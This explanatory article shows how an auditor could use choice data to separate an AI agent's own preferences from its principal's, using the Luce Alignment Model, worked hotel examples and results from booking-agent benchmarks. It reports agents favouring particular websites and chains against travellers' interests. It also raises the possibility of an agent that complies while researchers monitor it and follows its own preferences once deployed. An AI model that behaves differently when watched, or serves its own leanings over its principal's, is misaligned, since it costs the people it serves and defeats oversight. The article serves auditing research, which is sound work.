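# When choice data can separate an AI agent's own goals from its principal's goals

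## The auditor's question and the models used to answer it

An AI agent may shop or book travel for a person or organisation, which economists call the principal. Economists have long studied agents whose aims differ from their principal's. Some of an AI agent's choices may follow the principal's preferences, and others may follow its own. An auditor who sees only the choices wants to know the share of each. The choices may not reveal this share, however many the auditor collects, and economists call this a question of identification. Whether they do depends on which options the agent had, whether the auditor also sees choices the principal made, and how much one assumes about how each of them chooses.

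*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. One task offered a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a guest rating of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a rating of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across the tasks that offered two hotels, the models saw identical listings, but the average price they booked ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. If a traveller doesn't say how to weigh price against quality, the price they pay will depend on which model does the booking.

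A leaning can also attach to the website behind a listing, as Song, Park and colleagues found in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026). They had 12 agent models search the web for products, accommodation and scholarly papers, and compared items that met the same requirements at the same position in the results. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. The researchers then compared items of which one met one requirement fewer. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the worse item won 68% of the comparisons in which the agent picked exactly one of them. With the sites reversed it won 2%. (Both figures are medians.)

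Suppose a single traveller's agent keeps booking through Booking.com. She may have an account there and like it, in which case the bookings follow her preferences. Or she may not care which site the agent uses, and the agent's own preference decides. The bookings look the same either way, and more bookings like them wouldn't help. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor needs a description of how the traveller and the agent each choose, exact enough that the explanations lead to different predictions in at least some situations.

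### Menus, weights and mixtures

Such descriptions come from stochastic choice theory, the branch of economics that treats choice as random (Strzalecki, *Stochastic Choice Theory*, 2025). A menu, which some papers call a slate, is the set of options offered in one choice. The choice probability, ρ(x,S), is the long-run frequency with which the chooser picks option x when the menu S is presented repeatedly. With a language model, the researcher has to decide what counts as repetition. Kireyev ran every model at temperature zero, a setting at which a model returns its most likely answer, so repeating an identical prompt would have revealed little. Kireyev instead varied the listings, redrawing the price and room type and slightly changing the review score each time a pair of hotels reappeared.

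The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the simplest rule for choice probabilities in 1959. Under the Luce rule, also called logit, every option has a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is that weight divided by the total weight of all options on the menu. Suppose a traveller gives the Harbour hotel weight 3, the Station weight 2 and the Garden weight 1. From all three, she picks the Harbour half the time, the Station a third of the time and the Garden a sixth of the time. Without the Garden, she picks the Harbour with probability 3/5 and the Station with probability 2/5. Only the proportions between weights matter, so weights of 6, 4 and 2 give the same probabilities.

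The odds between the Harbour and the Station are 3 to 2 on both menus. Under the Luce rule, the odds between two options are the same in every menu containing both. This characteristic property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It is often doubtful as a description of people. If the Garden were a near copy of the Station, we would expect it to take bookings mainly from the Station, but a Luce chooser can't behave that way.

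Random utility models are a much wider family that includes the Luce rule. In these models, the chooser draws a ranking of all the options at random and takes the highest-ranked option available. The Luce rule results when the top place is filled with probabilities proportional to the weights, and each later place is filled in the same way from the remaining options. The ranking Harbour, Station, Garden then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Three rankings place the Harbour above the Station, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10, which add up to 3/5, the Luce probability of choosing the Harbour over the Station. Other distributions over rankings need not satisfy IIA.

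A finite mixture makes each choice by picking one of a few choice rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and applying it. Economists call a mixture of Luce rules a mixed logit. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that a mixed logit with enough components can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. An auditor learns little from a mixture that flexible, but a good deal more from one with only two components.

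### The Luce Alignment Model

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applied the two-component mixture to delegated choice under the name Luce Alignment Model. The principal follows a Luce rule ρH with weights u. The agent, acting for nobody, would follow a Luce rule ρA with weights v. On each occasion the agent uses the principal's rule with probability α, its compliance, and its own rule with probability 1 − α, the own share. The choice probabilities that the auditor observes are therefore

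ρAI(x,S) = αρH(x,S) + (1 − α)ρA(x,S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S),

where u(S) and v(S) are the total weights of the menu. The rule ρA is hypothetical, since the agent always acts for somebody. The nearest thing to it in experiments may be what Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, call a model's prior: its choices under a default shopping prompt that states no preferences.

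One of Suleymanov's numerical examples fits the three hotels. The traveller has weights 3, 2 and 1, the agent's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half.

| Rule | Harbour, of three | Station, of three | Garden, of three | Harbour, of two | Station, of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, ρH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent's own, ρA | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Observed, ρAI | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

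The agent's odds between the Harbour and the Station are even when all three hotels are on the menu, and 7 to 8 without the Garden. The agent violates IIA, although each of its two components satisfies it, because the Garden takes half of the choices that follow v but only a sixth of those that follow u. Five in eight of the remaining bookings then follow u, compared with one in two when the Garden is off the menu, so the odds shift towards the traveller's favourite. A single Luce rule could not produce this shift, which is why the identification results use violations of this kind.

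The model assumes that α is the same on every menu, so the agent defers equally often whether the rooms are cheap or expensive. It also assumes that each choice follows one set of weights or the other, which rules out an agent that compromises between two goals in a single choice. Suleymanov distinguishes five special cases of this model.

| Case | Condition | The agent's choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
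| Aligned | v = λu for some λ > 0 | Equal the principal's at any compliance |
| Compliant | α = 1 | Equal the principal's whatever v is |
| Misaligned | v is not proportional to u | Differ from the principal's on some menus unless α = 1 |
| Autonomous | α = 0 | Follow v alone |
| Adversarial | v = λ/u for some λ > 0 | Mix the principal's rule with one that reverses her ranking |

The cases overlap. A compliant agent may have any v, and an adversarial agent is also misaligned unless its principal is indifferent among all the options. The definition of "adversarial" is narrow. For the traveller above, it requires weights in the proportions 2, 3 and 6. An agent with weights 1, 2 and 3 also reverses her ranking, but it is misaligned, not adversarial.

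"Misaligned", on the other hand, covers more than it does in ordinary speech. An agent with weights 9, 4 and 1 ranks the hotels exactly as the traveller does, but it picks her favourite 64% of the time, while she picks it half the time. Its weights are not proportional to hers, so it is misaligned. This could well happen in practice, since Kireyev found that more capable language models choose more consistently. A consistent agent serving a less consistent principal would count as misaligned even if both ranked every option the same way.

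### Why alignment and compliance come apart

Alignment is how similar v is to u, and compliance, α, is how often the agent uses u. An aligned agent and a misaligned but fully compliant one leave identical records. If α falls from 1 to 0.9 after a software update, the aligned agent's choices don't change, because v and u are the same. The misaligned agent now makes a tenth of its choices using v, and an auditor can't learn v from its earlier record, because it made all of those choices using u.

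In Suleymanov's analysis of the principal's welfare, a small departure from perfect alignment probably does little damage at any level of compliance, but a small drop from perfect compliance can do a lot if v is far from u. The model is linear in α, so the expected loss on a given menu is the drop in compliance multiplied by the difference in value between what the principal's rule picks and what the agent's own rule picks. If the principal's rule books at $247 a night on average and the agent's own at $393, a drop of 0.1 in compliance adds about $15 a night, which most travellers could afford. The problem is more serious where one bad choice is very expensive, or where compliance falls for a reason that no test reproduces. For example, Suleymanov raises the possibility of an agent that complies while researchers monitor it and returns to its own preferences once deployed.

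### Identification and estimation

Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, most of them variations on a single idea. The parameters are identified if only one set of values fits the choice probabilities, which the auditor would know exactly with unlimited data. Estimation means approximating those values from a finite number of choices. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation because no estimator can be relied on to converge to the true value of an unidentified parameter as the data grow.

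The three hotels show how identification fails. Suppose the auditor offers only the full menu, and the agent books each hotel a third of the time. These frequencies fit both the mixture with α = 1/2 and a fully compliant agent whose principal is indifferent among the hotels. A million more bookings from the same menu would measure the frequencies more precisely but would not narrow the range of possible α. Now suppose the auditor also learns that the principal's own probabilities on this menu are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Every α from 0 up to (not including) 2/3 still fits, with a suitable v for each. "Bounds" on the share are intervals like this one.

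Laboratory data show both the principal's and the agent's choices, while field data show only the agent's. Field data have an additional ambiguity called the label swap, in which exchanging u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every observed probability unchanged. In either setting, the data can determine a parameter only up to harmless conventions, such as the overall scale of the weights.

Several of the results for these models are also generic. A model is generically identified when identification fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, as a line has zero area inside a square. Lewbel explains this by imagining that the true parameters are drawn at random from the whole space, with zero probability of hitting a point where identification fails. Those points include v = λu, where α could be anything, and α = 1, where v could be anything. Developers are trying to build agents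 of these two kinds, so it is somewhat doubtful that they have zero probability. Agents near these points are also hard to identify. Lewbel discusses parameters that are only weakly identified, and quotes a 1983 conjecture by the econometrician Denis Sargan that an almost unidentifiable model is hard to tell from an unidentifiable one in finite samples.

### What the own share measures

The own share is the probability that a given choice comes from v, whether or not u and v agree on it. In the hotel example it is one half. Of the choices that follow v, a sixth go to the Harbour, the traveller's favourite, and a third go to the Station, which is as often as she would choose it herself. The displaced fraction is the share of bookings that move from one hotel to another when the agent's probabilities replace hers. It is only one sixth on the full menu, where bookings move from the Harbour to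 the Garden, and 2/15 on the two-hotel menu. The own share is one half on both menus because it describes where choices come from, while the displaced fraction also depends on how far ρA and ρH differ on the menu.

The own share is not an error rate, because an aligned agent with α = 0 has an own share of one and books exactly as its principal would. It doesn't measure harm either. The agent with weights 9, 4 and 1 arguably serves the traveller better when it follows v than when it follows u, and an own share of only 1% could be ruinous if v favours something very costly. The own share also doesn't identify which bookings came from v. By Bayes' rule, a booking at the Garden in the example came from v with probability 3/4 and a booking at the Harbour with probability 1/4, and the auditor can't do better than that from the choice alone.

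"Own preferences" likewise means only a stable pattern in choices. Of the 23 models in Kireyev's study that responded to the hotels' attributes, 11 preferred each of five big chains to an otherwise comparable independent hotel, and seven still did after controls for neighbourhood. Kireyev notes that behaviour alone can't show whether the remaining tendency is a preference or a brand association learned in training, and that the agent books the chain either way. Song and colleagues deliberately produced a similar tendency by training agents on examples that paired a website with the better item more often than not, and the agents learned to favour that website. The weights v would reflect this learned tendency without implying that the agent intends it.

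The pattern does have to depend on the options themselves. The other five models in Kireyev's study chose the first hotel in the list 88% to 100% of the time. That pattern is very stable, but it depends on position, so no set of weights on hotels describes it. Kireyev treats it as a failure that rules out estimating preferences.

Sometimes v comes from the principal. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that misalignment can arise because people cannot fully articulate what they want, even if the agent has no preferences of its own. In the experiment, one AI agent received a subject's 13 earlier choices and another received the subject's written prompt, and both then predicted the subject's choices in new problems. The choices led to better predictions for about half of the subjects, and the prompt did for a quarter. With laboratory data, u comes from choices the principal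 made herself, so an agent that consistently departs from u because it follows a poor prompt exactly has an own share of one. With field data, Suleymanov interprets u as the weights that the agent perceives its principal to have, so the same misreading would be part of u and count as compliance.

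## When the principal's choices are also observed

An auditor with laboratory data sees which hotels the traveller books for herself and which the agent books for her. Suleymanov assumes that these records give ρH and ρAI exactly for every possible menu of the options. The traveller's weights follow from ρH alone. If the Harbour has weight 1, another hotel's weight is the probability that she picks it divided by the probability that she picks the Harbour, on any menu with both. This gives the Harbour, the Station and the Garden weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which are the earlier weights of 3, 2 and 1 divided by 3. Finding α and v is harder and relies on the agent's violations of IIA.

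### Why mixing two rules breaks IIA

Suleymanov first shows that the agent's choices satisfy IIA on all menus only if α is 0, α is 1, or v is proportional to u. With three or more options, an agent that mixes two different Luce rules therefore violates IIA somewhere.

Like the Garden earlier, a third option z usually takes a different fraction of the choices that follow u than of those that follow v, so removing z shifts the odds between the other two options, x and y. The odds stay the same only if the two fractions are equal or if u and v give the same odds between x and y.

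Each option's ratio is its weight under u divided by its weight under v. With u at 3, 2 and 1 and v at 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is 3 for the Harbour, 1 for the Station and 1/3 for the Garden. Option z takes equal fractions only if its ratio equals the combined ratio of x and y, (u(x) + u(y)) / (v(x) + v(y)). The combined ratio is a weighted average of their individual ratios, so it lies strictly between them if they differ.

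If x and y have different ratios and z is any third option, then either removing z shifts the odds between x and y, or z's ratio lies strictly between theirs. In the second case, removing y must shift the odds between x and z, because y's ratio lies outside the range between the ratios of x and z and so can't equal their average.

### Own and composite instability

Suleymanov measures a violation by cross-multiplying the odds. Choose two options x and y, and two menus S and T that both contain them. Suleymanov calls such a combination a tuple. The own instability of a choice rule ρ is

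Δ(ρ) = ρ(x,S)ρ(y,T) − ρ(y,S)ρ(x,T).

It is zero if the odds of choosing x over y are the same on menus S and T, and positive if they are higher on S. The further it is from zero, the worse the odds on one menu predict the odds on the other.

Composite instability makes the same comparison across two choosers. It takes the probabilities on S from one of them and those on T from the other, does this both ways round, and adds the results:

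Φ(ρ,ρ′) = ρ(x,S)ρ′(y,T) − ρ(y,S)ρ′(x,T) + ρ′(x,S)ρ(y,T) − ρ′(y,S)ρ(x,T).

Comparing a rule with itself gives Φ(ρ,ρ) = 2Δ(ρ), which is zero for a Luce rule. For two Luce rules with weights u and v, let r be the ratio of u to v, so that r(x) = u(x)/v(x) for an option and r(S) = u(S)/v(S) for a menu. The expression then simplifies to

Φ(ρH,ρA) = v(x)v(y) × [r(x) − r(y)] × [r(T) − r(S)] ÷ (u(S)u(T)).

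The first square bracket is zero when the two options have the same ratio, and the second is zero when the two menus have the same ratio. These are the two conditions under which the odds did not shift above.

To find α, substitute the mixture ρAI = αρH + (1 − α)ρA into the agent's own instability and multiply out:

Δ(ρAI) = α²Δ(ρH) + (1 − α)²Δ(ρA) + α(1 − α)Φ(ρH,ρA) = α(1 − α)Φ(ρH,ρA).

The terms in α² and (1 − α)² vanish because ρH and ρA each satisfy IIA. Substituting the mixture into the composite instability of the agent and the principal gives

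Φ(ρAI,ρH) = 2αΔ(ρH) + (1 − α)Φ(ρH,ρA) = (1 − α)Φ(ρH,ρA).

Dividing the expression for Δ by the expression for Φ leaves

α = Δ(ρAI) ÷ Φ(ρAI,ρH).

The auditor can compute both quantities from the two records without knowing v. Because Δ(ρAI) equals α times Φ(ρAI,ρH) on every tuple, Φ is nonzero wherever Δ is nonzero, so the auditor can safely divide by Φ after finding a violation.

Because of the factor α(1 − α), the agent's instability Δ is largest when it follows each rule half the time. At 99% compliance, Δ is only about 4% of that maximum, so an auditor who observes a finite number of choices could easily miss it.

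Once α is known, the auditor subtracts the principal's part of the mixture and rescales what is left:

ρA(x,S) = [ρAI(x,S) − αρH(x,S)] ÷ (1 − α).

The odds in ρA then give v in the same way that the odds in ρH gave u.

### The three hotels again

Suleymanov's example includes four menus. The auditor observes the agent's and the traveller's probabilities in the table below and has to work out those in the last column. Each cell gives the probabilities in the order its row lists the hotels.

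| Menu | Agent, ρAI | Principal, ρH | Recovered ρA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Harbour, Station | 7/15, 8/15 | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Harbour, Garden | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Station, Garden | 8/15, 7/15 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 3/5 |

Let x be the Harbour and y the Station, with all three hotels on S and only these two on T. Then

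Δ(ρAI) = 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45,

Φ(ρAI,ρH) = 1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 2/45,

and α is 1/45 divided by 2/45, or one half. On the full menu, the Harbour's probability under ρA is (1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1/6. The same subtraction fills in the rest of the column, in which the odds between the three hotels are 1 to 2 to 3. That gives v = (1, 2, 3) against u = (1, 2/3, 1/3).

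Comparing the Station with the Garden, with and without the Harbour on the menu, gives Δ = −1/45 and Φ = −2/45, so α is again one half. Comparing the Harbour with the Garden, with and without the Station, doesn't determine α. The agent books the two equally often on both menus, so Δ is zero, and Φ is also zero. The Station takes a third of the choices that follow u and a third of those that follow v, so removing it doesn't change the mixture. In the formula, u(S)/v(S) and u(T)/v(T) are both 1/3.

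If an auditor had offered only these two menus, α could still be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, even though the agent and the traveller choose differently on both. The full menu alone gives the same range. Adding the menu with the Harbour and the Station narrows α to exactly one half.

### Identical records, and agents that satisfy IIA

By Suleymanov's laboratory theorem, if ρAI and ρH differ on at least one menu, the auditor can recover α, as well as u and v up to scale. If ρAI and ρH are the same on every menu, the auditor can recover only u.

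If the records are identical, the agent may be fully compliant or fully aligned. Both Δ and Φ are zero on every tuple, and further choices made for the same principal won't change that. The same problem arises in *Behavioral Influence* (Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu, 2019), which models two people who influence each other's choices. In its example, colleagues Dan and Bob both read the BBC most often, but Dan's own tastes favour the Daily Mail, and he gives Bob's behaviour five times as much weight as those tastes. The model can uncover this because Dan's and Bob's choice probabilities differ. The paper excludes pairs of people with identical probabilities, because shared tastes and pure imitation would then look the same, and notes that observing each person choosing alone could separate the two explanations. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be its choices under a default prompt.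 These would help only if the agent has the same v when it serves nobody in particular as when it departs from a principal's wishes.

The other special case is an agent that satisfies IIA everywhere but whose choices differ from its principal's. IIA holds everywhere only under full compliance, full alignment, or α = 0. The first two would make the agent's choices identical to the principal's, so α must be 0.

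This is a drastic conclusion about an agent that may be quite close to its principal. The agent with weights 9, 4 and 1 satisfies IIA and ranks the hotels as the traveller does, yet its own share comes out at one. The reasoning also depends entirely on assuming that each choice follows either u or v. An agent that combined the two into a single set of weights, and so partly deferred to its principal in every choice, would also satisfy IIA and be assigned an own share of one.

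### Data that the model cannot fit

The formula for α works with any informative tuple, so the auditor can compute α from several tuples and check whether the results agree. In the hotel example, the agent's choices on four menus give five free probabilities. Once the auditor knows u, the model has three free parameters (α and two relative weights in v), which leaves two restrictions to test. With five options, there are 26 menus of two or more options and 49 free probabilities but only five parameters, so the model is much easier to refute.

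Suleymanov sets out five axioms that the two records satisfy if and only if the Luce Alignment Model fits them.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positivity | The agent and the principal each choose every available option with some positive probability |
| H-IIA | The principal's own choices satisfy IIA |
| Proportionality | Δ(ρAI) and Φ(ρAI,ρH) keep the same proportion across all tuples |
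| Bounded instability | Δ never has the opposite sign to Φ and is smaller in absolute value, unless both are zero |
| Bounded divergence | If Δ is not zero, the agent chooses each option more than α times as often as the principal does |

Proportionality requires every informative tuple to give the same α. Suppose that the agent in the hotel example defers to the traveller 60% of the time when the menu is just the Harbour and the Station, and 50% of the time on all other menus. Its probability of picking the Harbour from that menu rises from 7/15 to 37/75, which is less than three percentage points. The tuple with the Harbour and the Station then gives Δ = 1/225 and Φ = 5/225, for an α of 0.2, while the tuple with the Station and the Garden still gives 0.5. Neither figure is an average of the agent's true rates of deference, and the first fell even though the agent became more compliant.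 But the auditor can at least tell from the disagreement that something is wrong with the model.

An agent's compliance could plausibly vary with the number of options. In the model of Chambers and colleagues, a person's own tastes gain influence as the menu grows, and Dan follows Bob about 88% of the time when choosing between two news sites and 83% when choosing among three. A shopping agent might likewise defer less when a long list gives it more room to apply its own criteria.

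Bounded instability keeps α between 0 and 1. Bounded divergence ensures that subtracting αρH from the agent's choice probabilities never gives a negative result. For example, if α is one half and the traveller books the Harbour half the time, the agent must book it more than a quarter of the time.

None of the axioms requires the agent's own rule to satisfy IIA. It follows from the others. Without assuming anything about ρA beyond the mixture itself, the expansion gives

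Δ(ρAI) = (1 − α)²Δ(ρA) + αΦ(ρAI,ρH).

If Δ(ρAI) equals αΦ(ρAI,ρH) on every tuple, as proportionality requires, then Δ(ρA) must be zero on every tuple. The auditor can therefore check that the hypothetical rule ρA is a Luce rule without observing the agent when it has no principal.

H-IIA is the axiom most likely to fail, because people violate IIA in well-known ways. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* traces the evidence to Amos Tversky's work in the 1970s, in which adding an option similar to an existing one changed the odds between the original options. Huber, Payne and Puto later found that adding a decoy can raise the probability of choosing one of the original options. In the usual design, the decoy is clearly worse than one original option but not clearly worse than the other.

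Suppose an agent perfectly copies a principal who violates IIA. Then ρAI equals ρH, and Φ(ρH,ρH) is twice Δ(ρH), so the formula gives α = 1/2 on every tuple where she violates IIA. The data would also pass the proportionality test. An auditor would probably notice that the two records were identical, but an agent that copied her 99% of the time would also get an estimate near 1/2 on any tuple where her violation was large.

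An auditor should therefore test the principal's choices for IIA before using them. The classical tests of the Luce rule require data from every menu or every pair of options, which real datasets usually lack. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives conditions that work for any collection of menus.

### Measuring what the principal would choose

The theorem takes ρH as given, but someone has to measure it. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues collected something close to the data the theorem requires. Each of 141 people chose six times from each of the 26 menus that can be made from five lotteries. That made 156 choices per person, plus 40 distractor questions that made the repeats harder to recognise. The task was fairly quick, with a median session of a little over 13 minutes in the group whose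 times the researchers recorded.

Six choices per menu are too few to show much about one person, however. The researchers tested whether each participant's choices fitted any random utility model, which is a much weaker condition than IIA. They found strong evidence against it for four people. For 93 others the evidence favoured it, but by a conventional scale was "not worth more than a bare mention". With six choices, the standard error of a probability near one half is about 0.2, much larger than the 0.03 difference by which the agent violates IIA in the hotel example. People also don't always have a stable probability to measure. One participant, on all ten two-lottery menus, picked one lottery at first and then switched to the other for all the remaining choices.

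People vary their choices, so treating ρH as a set of probabilities is reasonable. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between the same lotteries three times, with other questions in between, and 90% gave different answers at least once. When the repeats were consecutive and announced beforehand, 71% still did. The variation occurred almost entirely on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers to consecutive repeats said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. A traveller asked three times in a row might vary her bookings for the same reason, so the ρH an auditor measures may depend on the spacing of the questions.

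### Past choices against written instructions

Asking the principal what she wants would be much easier than observing her choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared an AI agent that worked from people's past choices with one that worked from their written prompts. The subjects, adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The agents, both running Claude Opus 4.5, then predicted their choices from 13 new, similar pairs. These predictions could determine a subject's bonus, which gave subjects a reason to write useful prompts. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, leaving 267.

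| Information used for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The same choices, in a standard statistical model of risk preferences | 75% |

The prompts produced about two-thirds as much improvement as the choices did. Much of the remaining gap seems to arise because subjects have difficulty putting their preferences into words, since prompts that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices. Results were similar with GPT-5.4 as the agent, except that the prompts it wrote were no better than the subjects' own. Subjects were also poor at judging whether prompts or choices served them better. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% delegated to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly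 better than chance.

This is a reason for an auditor to measure u from choices. If the auditor took u from a prompt, errors in the prompt would become errors in the benchmark. The choice of source also affects how models compare. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the prompt and the past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If an auditor measures compliance against the subjects' choices, a model that gives more weight to instructions could look less compliant simply because the instructions were poor.

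But a match rate of 74% does not imply an own share of 26%. Suppose a subject would pick one of two lotteries in 70% of repetitions. An agent that always predicts that lottery will match her 70% of the time, and no agent that sees only the question can do better. A fully compliant agent in the Luce Alignment Model picks the lottery 70% of the time, as she does, so it matches her in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training an agent to maximise its match rate would therefore move it away from ρH.

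The experiment doesn't provide the probabilities for the Δ/Φ formula either. Each subject saw each pair only once, so no subject's ρH is known. Even unlimited repeats would not have been enough, because Δ measures a kind of IIA violation that can be observed only when two different menus share two options. At least one of those menus must have three or more options, so an auditor who sees only choices from pairs can't observe this violation in the agent or the principal.

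One way to use fewer choices may be to assume, as the statistical model does, that people maximise expected utility with some random error. The model then has to estimate only a few parameters from a person's choices, instead of a separate probability for every menu. With thirteen choices, it predicted as well as Claude did. When Claude was the predictor, as few as two choices gave the same accuracy as the written prompt, provided they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from expected utility.

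This more economical approach requires a stronger assumption about the principal. Three-quarters of the subjects showed at least one pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility. Each additional pattern reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when the agent had the prompt and by 2.6 points when it had the choices. Instructions also seem to help least when they come from people whose preferences are hardest to model.

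### Principals with known preferences

An auditor who invents the principal can set u instead of measuring it. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) gave two small models explicit numerical weights for what a customer valued and asked them to choose among four options for travel, cloud computing or software. GPT-5.4 Mini chose the best option in 73% of 1,440 tasks, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 56%.

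Here the principal's inability to express her preferences can't explain the departures. The models also didn't overlook her main priority. When Gupta asked them in a follow-up to report the largest weight, both answered correctly every time, although the follow-up used only 12 distinct prompts. The average loss was small, about 0.02 for Mini and 0.06 for Nano on a scale from 0 to 1. The departures seem more likely to come from errors in combining the weights than from a rival goal.

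The Luce Alignment Model has no separate category for error. Suppose the principal would always choose the best option, and the agent sometimes picks one of the four at random instead. The model would describe these random picks as an own rule v with equal weights. Since a random pick is right a quarter of the time, the scores of 73% and 56% would correspond to a compliance of about 0.64 and 0.41, and the own shares would be 0.36 and 0.59, even though the agent had no goal of its own. Nearly equal weights in the recovered v would suggest careless errors, while weights that strongly favour one hotel chain would be harder to explain as carelessness.

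## When only the agent's choices are observed

A traveller who hands all her bookings to an agent no longer leaves a record of what she would have chosen herself, so the auditor has only field data. Suleymanov expects these to be much more plentiful than laboratory data, and they come from an agent that has less reason to think anyone is testing it. With enough variety in the menus, the auditor can usually work out both sets of weights and how often the agent uses each, but can't tell from the bookings which set belongs to the traveller.

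### The label swap

Suleymanov's second example has four options, here called the Harbour, the Station, the Garden and the Park. Suppose a new traveller gives them weights of 1, 2, 4 and 5, while her agent's own weights are 5, 4, 2 and 1 and its compliance is 3/4. Another traveller has weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1, while her agent's own weights are 1, 2, 4 and 5 and its compliance is 1/4. Both agents make three-quarters of their choices using the weights that favour the Park and a quarter using those that favour the Harbour, so their choice probabilities are the same on every menu. An auditor can therefore learn that an agent serves two conflicting aims in proportions of 3 to 1, but not which aim is the principal's, so the own share could be either 1/4 or 3/4.

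Statisticians call this problem label switching, and it affects every kind of mixture. According to *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017), one can infer only the mixing distribution, which here means the two sets of weights and the probability of each. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) mentions a household version, in which purchase records show what a couple bought but not which partner decided.

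The auditor can still answer any question whose answer stays the same when the two sets of weights are swapped. For example, half of the bookings on the full menu would move to a different hotel if the agent switched entirely from one set to the other. This share measures how much the two aims conflict, regardless of which one is the agent's. The auditor can also predict the agent's choices from new menus, and can check whether the agent is adversarial in Suleymanov's sense, because if v is proportional to 1/u, then u is proportional to 1/v.

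But the harm to the traveller depends on α. If α is 3/4, the agent displaces one in eight of the bookings she would have made from the full menu. If α is 1/4, it displaces three in eight.

### An equation for each weight

To find the weights, Suleymanov uses one half of the composite instability Φ from the laboratory setting. The cross instability from one rule to another takes the probabilities on menu S from the first and those on menu T from the second:

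Γ(ρ,ρ′) = ρ(x,S)ρ′(y,T) − ρ(y,S)ρ′(x,T).

Substituting the mixture for the first rule and the principal's rule for the second gives

Γ(ρAI,ρH) = αΔ(ρH) + (1 − α)Γ(ρA,ρH) = (1 − α) × [v(x)u(y) − v(y)u(x)] ÷ (v(S)u(T)).

The term in Δ(ρH) vanishes because the principal follows a Luce rule. If T is fixed as the menu {x,y} and S varies, only v(S), the total of the agent's own weights on S, changes in the expression, so 1/Γ is proportional to v(S).

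Total weights add up in a simple way. With four options x, y, z and t,

v({x,y,z,t}) + v({x,y}) = v({x,y,z}) + v({x,y,t}),

because each side counts x and y twice and z and t once. The reciprocals of the four cross instabilities must therefore satisfy the same equation:

1/Γ({x,y,z,t}) + 1/Γ({x,y}) = 1/Γ({x,y,z}) + 1/Γ({x,y,t}),

where the brackets show the menu used as S.

The auditor doesn't observe ρH, but on a menu of two options it depends on a single unknown. If x has weight 1 and y has weight κ, the principal picks x with probability 1/(1 + κ) and y with probability κ/(1 + κ). Each cross instability is then [κρAI(x,S) − ρAI(y,S)] ÷ (1 + κ). The factor 1 + κ is the same in all four and cancels. Writing

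R(S) = 1 ÷ [κρAI(x,S) − ρAI(y,S)],

the auditor has to solve

R({x,y,z,t}) + R({x,y}) = R({x,y,z}) + R({x,y,t}),

in which κ is the only unknown.

The true u(y) solves this equation, and so does v(y), because the derivation still holds with u and v exchanged. Multiplying out the four denominators gives a cubic equation, which generally has a third root. This root also solves the original equation, but it is spurious because it is not the weight of y under either rule.

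The method works only if u and v give different odds between x and y. If they give the same odds, the agent's odds are the same in every menu, and the auditor can read the weight of y under both rules directly from those odds.

### Solving for the four hotels

Let x be the Harbour, with weight 1 under both rules. The traveller's weights are then u = (1, 2, 4, 5) and the agent's are v = (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5). To find the Station's weights, the auditor needs the agent's choice probabilities on four menus. The equation becomes

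24/(4κ − 5) + 18/(7κ − 11) = 154/(34κ − 47) + 160/(35κ − 46),

and the cubic has roots 2, 4/5 and 263/196. The table shows the four terms of the equation at each root.

| Menu | Agent books Harbour | Agent books Station | R at κ = 2 | R at κ = 4/5 | R at κ = 263/196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four hotels | 1/6 | 5/24 | 8 | −40/3 | 65.3 |
| Harbour, Station | 7/18 | 11/18 | 6 | −10/3 | −11.2 |
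| Harbour, Station, Garden | 17/77 | 47/154 | 22/3 | −70/9 | −111.8 |
| Harbour, Station, Park | 7/32 | 23/80 | 20/3 | −80/9 | 165.9 |

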